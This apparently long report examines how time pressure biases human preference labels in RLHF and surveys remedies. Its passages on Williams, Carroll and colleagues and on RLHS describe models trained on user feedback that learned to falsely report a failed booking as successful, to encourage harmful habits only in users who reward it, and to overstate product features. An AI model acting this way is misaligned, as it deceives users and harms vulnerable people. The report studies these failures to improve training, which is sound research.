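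Preferences between chatbot answers can be less stable. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer 68% of the time. They did so 74% of the time when they had originally called one answer much better, and 59% when they had called it slightly better. The researchers therefore tested models only on the strong preferences. This makes the labels more reliable but discards the close comparisons, where saving a few minutes is most likely to decide a rater's choice.

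### Preferences that may not exist

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that developers should check whether a label reflects a preference before combining it with others. They distinguish four kinds of response, including non-attitudes and constructed preferences. A non-attitude comes from a rater who has no opinion but has to enter something. For example, one rater gave the same chatbot greeting, "Hi there! How can I help you today?", scores of 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. A rater forms a constructed preference on the spot from whatever stands out. Another rater scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and later at 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second.

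A measurement artifact comes from confusion or inattention, as when a rater gave 47 and then 1 to a reply that only repeated the user's words, while a genuine preference reflects the rater's values or tastes, though it may not be fully settled.

A developer can test a rater's labels by repeating an item on another day, rewording it without changing its meaning, swapping the order of two answers, or comparing the rater's judgements of different items that raise the same issue. Ghafouri and colleagues take instability over time as a sign of non-attitudes, sensitivity to wording as a sign of constructed preferences, and sensitivity to order as a sign that the rater is settling for the first acceptable answer.

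They applied some of these checks to two public datasets. In PRISM, a dataset of people's scores for chatbot replies, they found 44 cases in which one person had given the same reply scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. They classed 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artifacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. Because they selected these cases for being inconsistent, the proportions don't show how common non-attitudes are among labels in general.

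The second dataset, *PluriHarms* (2026), contains 150 prompts, each with harm ratings from 100 people. Ghafouri and colleagues found three pairs of prompts that made the same request in different words. In 16.7% of 281 cases, a rater's two scores differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a rewording of it.

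### What removing inconsistent raters changed

In the paper's best-known result, removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by about 13 points, but the details in the appendix support a smaller claim.

Ghafouri and colleagues split the PluriHarms raters at the median into a more consistent and a less consistent half. They then repeatedly drew five raters for each prompt and took the majority verdict. Drawing only from the more consistent half changed the verdict on 17 of 150 prompts (11%), compared with drawing from all raters. Drawing only from the less consistent half changed it on 11 prompts. The 18.6% figure is probably the sum of the two, 28 of 150. The 13-point figure is the difference between the two halves' average ratings. If the halves are equal in size, removing the less consistent one would raise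 the overall average by about 6.6 points.

An 11% change in safety verdicts would still matter. The consistent raters judged prompts to be more harmful, but that does not make them right. The study measured inconsistency by how much a person's ratings varied within a theme, such as privacy, compared with random groups of the same person's ratings. PluriHarms deliberately includes requests ranging from benign to clearly harmful, so a rater who carefully separates mild requests from severe ones on the same theme will look less consistent than one who rates them all as harmful. Ghafouri and colleagues also say it is unknown whether removing or down-weighting inconsistent raters would improve a reward model.

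### Consistently convenient

Ghafouri and colleagues did not test time pressure. Their checks would catch some of its effects, such as random clicking by a tired rater. But a rater who always picks the shorter answer passes these checks and Liu and colleagues' self-consistency check, so she appears to have a genuine preference. Ghafouri and colleagues call consistency "necessary but not sufficient" because a rater can consistently apply an odd reading of "helpful".

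Filtering out inconsistent raters can make a bias toward convenience worse. Suppose 20 of 100 raters always choose the shorter answer, and the other 80 read carefully but sometimes change their minds. If the filter removes a quarter of the careful raters and none of the others, the share who choose by length rises from 20% to 25%.

Repeats are still worth including because they are cheap and reveal noise. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5 to 8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items before each repeat and at least 15 to 20 repeats per rater. In their example, this adds $250 to a $5,000 budget. Rewording items is harder because someone has to write versions that differ only in wording.

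### An audit for distress, adapted to speed

A developer needs to know the rater's working conditions to detect a steady preference for quick answers. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk designed their audit to test their idea that distressing work leads raters to favour emotionally validating replies. They make five predictions but do not discuss speed, so the right-hand column of the table is this report's extension of their list.

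| Prediction about distress | Counterpart for time pressure |
|---|---|
| Raters favour validating replies more as their exposure to distressing content grows | Raters favour quick answers more as quotas tighten |
| A model's validating style is strongest on prompts about trauma or loneliness and weakest on neutral ones | The preference for quick answers is strongest where the thorough answer takes much longer to check |
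| Models whose raters worked under different conditions differ most on emotional prompts | Such models differ most on questions that take time to answer well |
| On distress prompts, affected models offer more validation relative to advice or referrals | Affected models leave out more warnings and follow-up questions |
| On borderline safety prompts, such as those about suicidal thoughts, affected models give support instead of a stock refusal | None |

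Only the first prediction is about raters themselves, and testing it requires records that companies keep private. The others are about finished models, so outsiders can look for the predicted style without seeing any labels. But a company may have chosen a warm or brief style on purpose, so finding that style doesn't show that raters' convenience caused it.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk plan a pilot to test whether they can measure the style reliably. It would use 200 prompts, 50 each on trauma, loneliness, neutral questions and borderline safety cases. Three versions of the open model Tulu 3 8B, saved at successive stages of training, would each answer every prompt five times, giving 3,000 replies. Software would then measure features such as the number of validating phrases and how early the first one appears.

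The measurements have to meet standards set in advance. When the software sorts text into categories, it has to match independent reference labels with a kappa above 0.6. Numerical measures have to agree with the reference with an intraclass correlation above 0.7. Scores from a second set of replies to the same prompts should have a correlation above 0.7 with the first. The gap between emotional and neutral prompts has to differ across model versions by more than 0.3 standard deviations, and the result has to remain statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests.

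Even if the pilot met every standard, it would not show that strained raters caused the style. The three versions have no known differences in their raters' working conditions, and GPT-4o, not a person, judged the newly generated comparisons used in preference training. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk also say they have no direct evidence that raters' preferences shifted in this way or that such a shift entered any model's training data.

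The audit's checks on labels and their timestamps apply best to speed. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest looking for drift within a work session, sudden changes when a vendor alters its rules, and raters at one vendor changing together. The developer would track how often raters choose the quicker answer. A stable share would count against the hypothesis, as would a shift explained by changes in topic, model version or instructions. The developer would need to replace the audit's measures of emotional wording, which don't apply to speed, with measures of reading and handling time.

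They also point out that a reward model is usually tested on how well it predicts labels held back from training, and that if the same raters supplied those labels, the test has the same weakness as Airbnb's helpfulness score.

### Following one rater through a change of quota

Patent examiners are a good model for a test of quotas. A US examiner must either give reasons for rejecting an application or grant the patent. Rejecting an invention as obvious takes especially long, because the examiner has to piece together earlier work. Examiners get less time for each application as they are promoted. For applications about artificial intelligence, the time falls from 45.1 hours at one of the lower pay grades to 23.4 hours at the highest.

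Frakes and Wasserman (2014), in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, used 1.4 million applications to follow individual examiners through promotions that reduced the time allotted to each application. As that time fell by about half, the share of applications granted rose by 9 to 19 percentage points. Time pressure is a likely cause because supervisors assign most applications at random within a technical field, some pay rises leave the time unchanged, and the researchers could separate the effect of promotion from that of years of experience. The top promotions also bring less supervision, but the earlier ones do not.

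A developer could apply the same method to a cut in raters' timers like the one GlobalLogic's workers described. Suppose the answer that was quicker to check won 48% of comparisons before the cut and 56% afterwards. If its share also rose from 47% to 50% among raters whose timers stayed the same, perhaps because a new model wrote better short answers, the cut would account for about 5 of the 8 points. The developer should also look at pairs in which both answers take equally long to check. A shorter timer should have little effect on those, so a similar change there would suggest another cause.

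One can compare raters' labels from the start and end of a shift without changing their quota. *Assessing the Quality of Quality Assessment* (Ibanez and Toffel, 2017) reports a study of thousands of food-safety inspections. Inspectors recorded 3.15% fewer violations with each successive inspection in a day, and 5.07% fewer when an inspection risked keeping them past their usual finishing time. The decline over the day could be fatigue, but the second result looks more like convenience, since recording a violation takes time. The later journal version, *How Scheduling Can Bias Quality Assessment*, also found that inspectors recorded fewer violations when they had already spent more time inspecting that day.

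Such comparisons can mislead if the work changes during the day. Ibanez and Toffel checked that inspectors were not leaving cleaner kitchens until last. A study of Israeli parole boards found that favourable rulings fell from about 65% to almost none within a session, then recovered after a food break. Glöckner (2016), in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited*, used simulations to argue that the study had overestimated the effect of order. Raters could produce a similar pattern without becoming less careful if they put off long comparisons until the next day.

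Random order reduces this problem and also helps with the influence of earlier items. An annotator working on *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) noticed that, after several highly subjective texts in a row, they tended to give the next one a lower subjectivity score. If quick and thorough answers appear in random order throughout the shift, such effects should affect both kinds of answer about equally.

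Hidden repeats can show whether the rater or the material has changed. For *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), two people labelled text from research papers, including whether they found it annoying. One person's rate of "annoying" labels rose over time. The rate jumped between two batches labelled on different days but stayed flat within each, and that person gave 67 of 80 hidden repeats the same label as before.

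Long runs of the same label are another warning sign. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026), the average run for three annotators grew from about 1.4–1.5 labels to 1.7–1.9, and agreement fell most steeply in the later batches. Checking run lengths would catch a rater who keeps clicking on the left-hand answer, but not one who always picks the quicker answer, because that answer can appear on either side.

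### Checking labels against what happened next

If labels change after a quota cut, they may have improved, because raters may have favored long answers too much before. To tell whether the labels got better or worse, the developer needs evidence of what happened to the affected person, such as a repeat call about the same fault or a later correction to a patient's dose.

Frakes and Wasserman ran such a check on patents granted after promotions that cut examiners' time. Owners renewed these patents less often, and other patents generally cited them less. Both are signs of lower value, so the extra patents granted under tighter time limits were probably not ones that examiners with more time would have wrongly refused.

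A developer could compare how often customers call again about the same type of fault after support agents approve replies in quiet and busy periods. If approved replies failed more often in busy periods, approval would be a weaker sign of quality under pressure. But busy periods may also bring more difficult customers, for example during a network failure. The data would also be incomplete because each customer receives only one of the two replies. If the support agent sends the restart instructions, nobody learns whether the settings change would have prevented the second call.

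Outcomes can show that raters prefer answers that serve people badly, but not why they prefer them. Ignorance, poor instructions and time pressure could all lead to the same preference.

### Randomising the pressure

Random assignment can isolate the cause, because groups of raters formed by chance should differ only in the condition they work under. Beck and colleagues used it to test the effect of extra work rather than deadlines. They asked 2,784 people to check figures for greenhouse gas emissions that an AI had supposedly read from company reports. Half of them had to enter the correct value whenever they rejected a figure, while the others only had to mark it as wrong.

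People who had to enter a value rejected fewer figures, letting more errors through but also wrongly rejecting fewer correct figures. Their overall accuracy was 68%, against 66% for the other group, and the difference largely disappeared once the researchers controlled for other differences between participants. A vendor that checked only accuracy would therefore have missed the effect of the extra work. That effect can matter because approving a dangerous dose may injure a patient, while querying a safe one wastes only a little time.

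A similar experiment on preference labels could give two groups of raters the same comparisons and hourly pay, but give one group a two-minute timer and the other a ten-minute timer. In every pair, one answer would be quicker to read, check or use. The researchers would need to measure these times beforehand with raters who have no deadline.

The quicker answer should be better in half the pairs and worse in the other half. Otherwise, ordinary mistakes could look like convenience. In the router example, replacing 40% of the unpressured labels with coin flips raised the quick reply's share from 27% to 36%, even though coin flips don't favor speed. In a balanced set, coin flips raise the quicker answer's share where it is worse and lower it where it is better, so its total share stays near 50%, whereas convenience raises its share in both halves.

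Suppose the researchers want to detect an increase of 5 percentage points, from 50% to 55%. They accept a 5% risk of a false alarm and want 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the increase if it is real. The number of comparisons needed in each group is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.05² ≈ 1,570.

The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The product 0.5 × 0.5 is the variance of a choice that goes each way half the time, and the 2 accounts for the uncertainty in both groups' results. At 50 cents a label, the price in Ghafouri and colleagues' example, the 3,140 labels would cost $1,570. Detecting an increase of 2 points would take about 9,800 comparisons per group, while about 25 would be enough to detect a shift as large as the 38 points in the router example.

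The formula assumes that the labels are independent, but they are not if each rater supplies many. The researchers can correct for this by multiplying n by the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of labels per rater and ρ is the correlation between one rater's labels. With 50 labels per rater and a correlation of 0.05, the design effect is 3.45, and each group needs about 5,400 comparisons from 108 raters. Beck and colleagues, whose participants checked only ten tables each, planned for a design effect of 1.25, which would require about 1,960 comparisons per group.

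Assigning deadlines to whole teams would be much less efficient. Each group would need nearly 33,000 comparisons, assuming one label per rater, teams of 200 and a correlation of 0.1, the value Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk use as an illustration. Researchers could instead have every rater work under both deadlines in random order. This removes the effect of lasting differences between raters, though habits from the hurried session may carry over into the other.

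A short experiment with guaranteed pay leaves out the fear of losing a job. A vendor that already plans to relax a quota could run an experiment that includes this fear by randomly choosing which raters get the longer timer first, then comparing their labels with those of the raters still waiting. No rater would face more pressure than before.

### What a dataset should record

Most of these tests are impossible unless the vendor keeps the conditions of work alongside the labels.

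| Field | Use |
|---|---|
| Time limit, and whether the rater could see a countdown | Compares the same kind of task under different deadlines |
| Quota or target time, with the dates of any changes | Shows whether labels shifted when the target did |
| Pay scheme, including pay for time over the limit | Shows what a slow answer cost the rater |
| Position in the shift, and breaks | Reveals drift during the day and effects near the end |
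| Order of items, and which answer came first | Separates effects of order from effects of pressure |
| Permission to skip tasks or look things up | Shows whether the rater could have checked the answer |
| Expected time to read, check or use each answer | Identifies the convenient choice |

Breaks distort measurements of how long rating takes. In *Error Span Annotation* (2024), a study of how people rate machine translations, annotators took breaks of several minutes to several hours, which made it hard to tell how long the work itself took.

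Speed alone also doesn't show that a rater put convenience first. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) had seven people each compare 60 pairs of short stories, and their median times ranged from 108 to 418 seconds per pair. One fast annotator was an English major and professional reader who kept a steady pace. Leaving this person out changed the results about as much as leaving out much slower annotators.

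That description also shows the privacy problem, because in a group of seven, a colleague could probably recognise the professional reader and learn how fast that person works. Timestamps can reveal when someone sleeps, prays or cares for a child, and frequent breaks may point to an illness or a pregnancy. A manager who sees the records can also use them to rank workers, which would add to the pressure the developer is trying to measure.

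Records of how raters feel carry a greater risk. *Improving annotator selection in Active Learning* (2025) proposes a system that uses annotators' mood and fatigue to help choose who labels an item. This might spare a tired rater a difficult task, but a rater who loses paid work by reporting that she is tired will soon stop reporting it.

A developer can usually publish time limits, quotas and pay schemes for a whole project with little risk to workers' privacy, because these describe the job more than the person. Shift positions and breaks need more protection. The developer could publish them in broad bands, such as the first or last hour of a shift, replace names with codes that differ between datasets, and withhold exact times from anyone who decides on pay or dismissal. Bands would make the within-rater tests less precise, so outside researchers might need supervised access to the full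 records, with the raters' consent.

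## How can training serve the people affected rather than the rater's convenience?

If a developer finds that time pressure has distorted its labels, it can change how raters work, what it asks them, how it uses their answers, or whose judgement it relies on. Researchers developed most of these remedies for other problems, such as a bias towards long answers, so the evidence that they would correct the effects of a quota is indirect.

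### Taking rating out of the quota

The simplest remedy is to pay for rating time and leave it out of the productivity count. Suppose a support agent usually handles 2.5 chats an hour and spends one hour of an eight-hour day labelling. At her usual pace, she handles 17.5 chats in the other seven hours. Dividing by all eight hours gives 2.2 an hour, which makes her look slower than her colleagues even though she still handled 2.5 an hour while working with customers. At Airbnb, labelling seems to have taken each support agent at least an hour a day, so counting that time could damage the record of someone who labelled carefully.

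The case for protected time rests mainly on incentive theory and on experiments with other tasks, such as searching for planets. Protected time also applies only to judgements that can wait. A support agent who clicks "send" during a chat is still under time pressure, so the developer should treat that click as weaker evidence than a label from the protected hour.

Even in that hour, she has a reason to favor answers that keep her calls short, such as suggestions to restart the router, because she will use the retrained assistant next month under the same handle-time target. Former support agents, or staff on a team without such a target, have no reason to want short calls. But they may know less about current products and policies, and if a vendor pays them per rating, they gain by reading quickly. Raters therefore need to have no stake in the assistant's answers and no quota to meet.

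Employers can also keep individual labels away from the managers who set pay. At NaviHealth, confidential ratings would have let a case manager record that a forecast was too short even while she followed it to keep her job. This would not have helped her patient, but it would have given the developer better data. In a small team, a manager may still guess who gave which rating. The developer also needs somebody to deal with careless raters, preferably a quality team that has no control over anyone's handle-time record.

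### Asking two questions

Asking raters "Which reply is better?" leaves them to decide whose interests count. A developer can instead ask "Which reply helps the customer more?" and "Which reply is easier for you to use?", then train a separate reward model on each set of answers. The second question gives raters a legitimate way to report what is convenient for them. Comparing the two sets of answers also shows the developer for which pairs of replies the support agent's interests conflict with the customer's.

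The closest precedent is asking raters to judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately. *Safe RLHF* (2023) did this and found that crowdworkers agreed with one another 69.0% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety, compared with 61.7% when they gave a single overall judgement. Agreement alone proves little, but *PKU-SafeRLHF* (2024) also found that models trained on separate preferences significantly outperformed models trained on a single set.

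Raters may not keep the two questions apart. In *Mitigating Cognitive Biases in Multi-Criteria Crowd Assessment*, Ito and Kashima (2024) asked crowdworkers to score 50 restaurant reviews and 36 job profiles on five criteria, including coherence and writing style. Some tasks covered one criterion, and others covered all five. When workers scored all five together, their scores for the same text were more alike. The average variance across criteria fell from 0.538 to 0.338 for reviews and from 0.558 to 0.404 for profiles. Psychologists call this a halo effect, in which one strong impression influences the other judgements.

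A support agent who finds the restart instructions easy to send may also rate them as helpful. Asking about convenience and helpfulness on different days, or asking different people, should reduce this effect, but it costs more. Ito and Kashima paid 2 cents for a score on one criterion and 5 cents for all five, so scoring all five separately would cost twice as much per text. The developer could save money by measuring convenience from call lengths and reading times, and asking raters only about helpfulness to the customer.

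Neither arrangement helps a rater who has not read the answer. If she sees only the neat table, she will use it to answer both questions.

### Capping convenience

A developer may want to keep some reward for convenience, because shorter calls also shorten the queue for other customers. With separate reward models, the developer can limit how much convenience counts. In the router example, the thorough reply A has a welfare advantage of 1, and the convenience of the quick reply B is worth 1.6 to a support agent under pressure. If the developer caps the convenience reward at 0.5, A keeps an advantage of 0.5. Under the same ideal training as before, with a coefficient of 0.2, the model would give A about 92% of the time instead of 5%. With this cap, convenience could outweigh only welfare advantages smaller than 0.5.

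Other methods set a limit on a total instead of capping one term. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) writes the objective of Safe RLHF as

maximise average reward − β × KL divergence, subject to average cost ≤ τ.

The reward comes from helpfulness labels and the cost from harmfulness labels. The coefficient β keeps the model close to the reference policy, and τ is the highest average harm the developer will accept. A call centre could use speed as the reward and harm to customers as the cost. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes a related method that stops pursuing a reward once the reward reaches a set value. This would suit a measure like handling time, which is useful up to a point.

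Average harm may stay below the limit τ even if one patient in 1,000 suffers kidney damage, as long as the other 999 are unharmed. *Contextual Multi-Objective Optimization* (2026) proposes stricter treatment for some interests, in which the system would first rule out actions that breach an active constraint, such as the protection of third parties, and only then weigh preferences such as concision. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that Safe RLHF gives no formal guarantee that the trained model will respect its limit, and tries to supply one. All these methods depend on labels that record the harm, so if raters never noticed the missing kidney warning, training would not penalise leaving it out.

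### When a tie-breaker takes over

Using convenience only to break ties can have a surprisingly large effect, even though it sounds safer than a cap. *CONCUR* (Leng, Si and colleagues, 2026) studies training methods that compare several answers to the same question. These methods rescale each reward so that it has a standard spread across those answers, then add the rewards.

Suppose all eight answers to a maths problem are correct, and a secondary reward favours short ones. The main reward is the same for every answer, so it contributes nothing. If one answer's brevity score is just 0.01 below the others, rescaling turns that difference into a combined score of −2.47. In another group, four answers are correct with full marks for brevity, and four are wrong and so earn no brevity reward. Each wrong answer scores −1.87, so training pushes harder against the slightly longer correct answer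 than against the wrong ones.

Leng and colleagues trained three language models on a mixture of maths, programming, instruction-following and writing, with a length reward for every task. Dropping the secondary rewards raised maths scores by more than seven points but lowered writing scores by more than four. Their alternative, CONCUR, never gives an answer a lower secondary score than another answer with a lower main reward. By default, it also gives equal secondary scores to all answers with a perfect main score. Across 15 benchmarks, it averaged more than four points above the method it modified.

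That second adjustment removes the tie-breaker among perfect answers. A competing method that kept it had the lowest maths score of the seven alternatives on all three models. These results concern length rewards, but customer service could produce similar ties. Both router replies restore the connection that day, so a reward based on whether the first call ended with a working connection would score them equally, and a tie-breaker based on convenience would favour the restart. The developer needs a measure of welfare that distinguishes the two replies before convenience can safely be used to break ties.

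### Estimating the choice without pressure

A developer can also collect labels under different amounts of pressure and estimate what raters would choose under none. Suppose a company randomly assigns support agents to a mild or a severe handle-time target, rated 1 and 4 on an invented pressure scale, and shows them the two router replies. Agents choose A in 65% of comparisons at pressure 1 and 35% at pressure 4.

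The log-odds are the logarithm of A's share divided by B's share, and they measure the gap between the replies on the Bradley–Terry scale. Here they are about 0.6 and −0.6. Three extra units of pressure lower them by 1.2, or 0.4 per unit, so going back from pressure 1 to pressure 0 gives

0.6 + 0.4 = 1.0, or a 73% share for A.

Pooling the two groups would have shown a tie at 50%. A reward model can use the same correction for a whole dataset:

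P(A preferred to B) = σ(score of A − score of B − k × pressure × minutes saved by B).

The reward model learns the scores and k together. In this example, B saves 4 minutes, so k is 0.1. The developer then drops the last term and trains the language model on the scores alone.

The calculation assumes that raters were assigned to targets at random, that pressure affects choices only through the minutes saved, and that each extra unit of pressure has the same effect on the log-odds. The estimate depends heavily on the last assumption. If the effect grows with the square of the pressure, the same two results imply a 66% share for A at zero pressure. If it grows with the square root, they imply 86%. A third group at pressure 2 would help, but the square, linear and square-root curves predict shares of 59%, 55% and 53% there, so the company would need many labels to tell them apart. Tighter targets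 may also make some raters click at random, which would further change the relationship between pressure and choices.

Extrapolation also magnifies chance errors. With 1,000 independent labels at each pressure level, the 95% range for A's share at zero pressure is roughly 69% to 77%, even if the line is straight. A direct test with 1,000 untimed labels would narrow the range to about 70% to 76%, using half as many labels and without assuming a straight line. The correction is most useful when raters cannot work without pressure, as on live calls, or when the developer already has many labels from periods with known targets. In either case, it recovers only what unhurried raters would choose, so the corrected labels will not account for kidney disease if those raters do not know about it.

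### What votes cannot reveal

A developer who has no record of the pressure on raters can use statistics to remove differences between them more easily than a bias they all share. *BA-DPO* (Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi, 2026) extends direct preference optimisation by giving each rater a number for how strongly they favour a feature the developer names, such as length. The number helps to explain that rater's choices during training but does not become part of the language model.

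They prove that the raters' votes are enough to estimate how their biases differ from one another but not their shared level of bias, just as A's 35% share in the router example could reflect either time pressure or a worse reply. By default, the method keeps the feature about as common as it was in the reference model, which is the developer's choice rather than a finding from the votes. Ferrara and colleagues suggest estimating the shared level from a small set of judgements by people known to be unbiased. It can also be estimated by varying the pressure, assuming the bias disappears at zero pressure.

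In one test, answers ended with a signature, and most of the 60 simulated raters favoured certain names. Ordinary training raised one favoured group's share of the signatures from about 50% to 96%. The new method removed 81 to 95% of such shifts. On real labels from MultiPref, ordinary training made a small model's answers 96 tokens longer, and the method removed about half the increase. Longer answers are sometimes better, so half may or may not be the right amount to remove.

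Another correction, designed only for length, removed more of the increase but left the model favouring shorter answers. At its published strength, it also made headings and lists more common. Ferrara and colleagues' method can correct for several features at once, but only those the developer names, so a developer who corrects only for length might miss hurried raters' preference for tables.

### Designing the data for the correction

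Such corrections need data that support causal inference. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) lists conditions that let a developer infer cause and effect from preference labels. One is that nothing unrecorded influences both which answers a rater sees and how she judges them. Assigning answers to raters at random can ensure this.

The data must also contain every relevant combination of features. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar note that answers are seldom both complete and concise. If every thorough answer in the data is also slow to read, no statistical method can show whether raters dislike thoroughness or the reading it requires.

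They tested a milder version with scores for truthfulness and for following instructions. When the two scores were uncorrelated in the training data, a reward model chose correctly on 69.3% of new pairs like those in training and on 64.5% of pairs in which the scores tended to move in opposite directions. When the training correlation was 0.9, accuracy barely changed on the pairs like those in training, at 67.6%, but fell to 57.8% on the others. Testing only on data like the training data would therefore have missed most of the damage. For hurried raters, the developer should commission short answers that include the kidney warning and long ones that leave it out.

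*RewardExplainer* (2026) edits answers to create missing combinations, such as a poor answer with a neat table. It adds a suspect feature, such as a style that the reward model overvalues, to the answer the rater rejected, then trains the reward model to keep preferring the other answer. This teaches the reward model that a neat table does not make a poor answer good. But the method relies on the rater's original choice, so if she chose an answer because of its table, the reward model is still trained to prefer that answer.

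Raters' reasons could help identify choices made for the rater's own convenience. In tests on simulated robot tasks, *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) found that reasons for a quarter of the comparisons were enough to improve a reward model's handling of unfamiliar cases. But a support agent is unlikely to write "it ended my call sooner" as her reason, especially if her manager can read it. Response times are no substitute for reasons, because Kaufmann and colleagues found a typical correlation of only −0.08 in the MultiPref dataset between how long a worker took and how strong the preference was.

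### Training on what happened next

A developer can train on what happened to the affected person instead of correcting raters' opinions. In the router example, it could train a reward model to predict, from the customer's question and the reply, how likely the customer is to call again about the same fault. The language model would then get a higher reward for replies with a lower predicted chance of a repeat call. Similar signals include denials that an insurer reverses on appeal, changes in a patient's health, and surveys sent weeks later.

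It can be hard to tell whether the reply caused the outcome. A customer may call back because the reply was wrong, because she skipped a step or because something else broke. When two replies are both reasonable, the company can choose between them at random and compare the results. A company with Alibaba's repeat-contact rate of 38% would need about 9,200 independent chats for each of the two versions to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 36%. An insurer or hospital cannot ethically randomise a choice it believes to be dangerous, so it has to compare similar patients and accept more uncertainty.

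Outcomes can also take months to appear, like the fault in the reminder code. Developers can use a surrogate measure, an early result that predicts the later one. For a patient taking lisinopril, blood pressure after two weeks might stand in for health years later. But too high a dose could improve the blood pressure reading while harming a patient with kidney disease. A surrogate that predicted health accurately before training may stop doing so once a model learns to improve the surrogate. Developers therefore have to keep following some patients to check that the surrogate still predicts their later health.

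Many affected people never report back, and a poor reply can look good if the people it failed are less likely to respond. Suppose a reply fixes the fault for 500 of 1,000 customers. If 20% of the customers it helped answer a survey but only 5% of the others do, the company receives 100 reports of success and 25 of failure. The survey shows an 80% success rate, although the true rate is 50%. The company could phone a random sample of the customers who did not answer. An insurer could ask an independent doctor to review a random sample of denials, including those that nobody appealed.

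### Showing raters a simulated outcome

Raters don't have to wait for the real outcome if a simulation can show them what is likely to happen. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a chatbot that advised shoppers. The chatbot could see the features of three products, while the shopper had to rely on what it said. If a shopper needed a television with 8K resolution and none of the three had it, a chatbot that claimed one did could still earn a high rating at the end of the conversation, before the shopper found out.

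Liang and colleagues trained some chatbots on ratings given straight after the conversation. For others, they simulated the shopper's purchase and revealed whether it met the requirement before the rating was given. A large language model played the shopper, the rater and the simulator. They argue that even an imperfect simulation can remove the incentive to deceive. As long as the simulator is not given the chatbot's claims, the chatbot cannot get a better simulated result by exaggerating.

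They then tested two of the trained chatbots on 200 people across ten shopping scenarios. Participants chose what to ask and received answers prepared in advance. They rated the service after deciding whether to buy, and again after learning whether the product met their needs. The utility score was −1 for an unsuitable purchase, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for a suitable purchase, depending on how close its price was to that of the cheapest suitable option.

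| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after a simulated outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the real result | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People were about equally satisfied with both chatbots until they learned what they had bought. This is strong evidence that the timing of a rating matters, at least when the outcome is a simple fact such as a screen's resolution.

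For the router replies, a simulation could show the rater that after reply B the connection drops again within an hour and the customer has to call back. This would help a rater who had not thought about the second call, but it would help less with a support agent who already expected that call and knew that a colleague would probably take it. The simulated outcome also adds reading, so she may skip it unless she is given more time. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that situations with many stages may need more elaborate simulations. A simulation that left out a patient's kidney disease, for example, would make a harmful reply look safe to the rater.

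### Asking the people affected

Asking customers directly takes the support agent's convenience out of the rating, but satisfaction is also a flawed measure. In Liang and colleagues' experiment, the first chatbot satisfied shoppers but left them slightly worse off, on average, than if they had bought nothing. Customers can judge only what they can see at the time, so a model trained on their satisfaction is rewarded for pleasing them whether or not it helps them.

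*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes a language model trained repeatedly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the model tried to book a ticket and the booking system returned an error that the user could not see. Users tended to give poor ratings when the model admitted the error, and the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded or to talk the user out of the trip.

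In another setting, users discussed harmful habits with a chatbot that acted as a therapist. Only 2% rewarded it for encouraging the habit, but the model learned to recognise those users from descriptions of their character. It encouraged their habits and gave the other 98% appropriate advice, so average satisfaction would have looked excellent. Similarly, a customer-service assistant could learn which customers are unlikely to complain and give the quick answer only to them.

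Williams and colleagues did not involve real users, so their experiment shows what training can produce but not how often it happens. They also note that hired raters have one advantage, because a model usually knows nothing about the person who will rate it and so cannot tailor its manipulation to them.

Researchers have more recently looked for standards that users cannot easily apply themselves. *What Users Cannot See* (2026) examines emotional support from chatbots, where a comforting reply may also endorse a harmful belief. Two language models scored 8,930 replies on nine dimensions, including ways of soothing, reframing and endorsing. The researchers checked these scores against ratings by clinically trained people and compared the judgements of experts, language models and laypeople.

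Companies can reduce the problem by asking customers factual questions some time after the conversation. A friendly tone has less influence on answers to "Has your connection dropped since we spoke?" than on answers to "How satisfied are you?" Such questions still miss harm that customers cannot detect, such as a wrong drug dose that has not yet caused symptoms.

### Replacing raters with AI judges

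An AI judge is a language model that rates other models' outputs. It has no handle-time target and can read every word of both answers in seconds. But developers have to teach it what a good answer is, often with human labels.

Some developers put a few rated examples in the judge's instructions. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) kept the answers fixed and changed only the balance of approvals and rejections in these examples. When most examples were approvals, the judge approved far more answers, which raised measured accuracy by 26.8 percentage points on one test of questions about videos and by 15.6 on another. An equal skew towards rejection had no such effect, and the judge stayed close to the human consensus.

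That asymmetry matters for logs from support work. T-Tech's support agents accepted 91.7% of suggestions to transfer a customer, so a random sample of ten of these decisions would contain about nine approvals. Balancing approvals and rejections in the examples is easy and removes the inflation, but it does not correct an example in which a hurried agent approved a bad transfer. The experiment covered only judges that accept or reject an answer, not judges that compare two.

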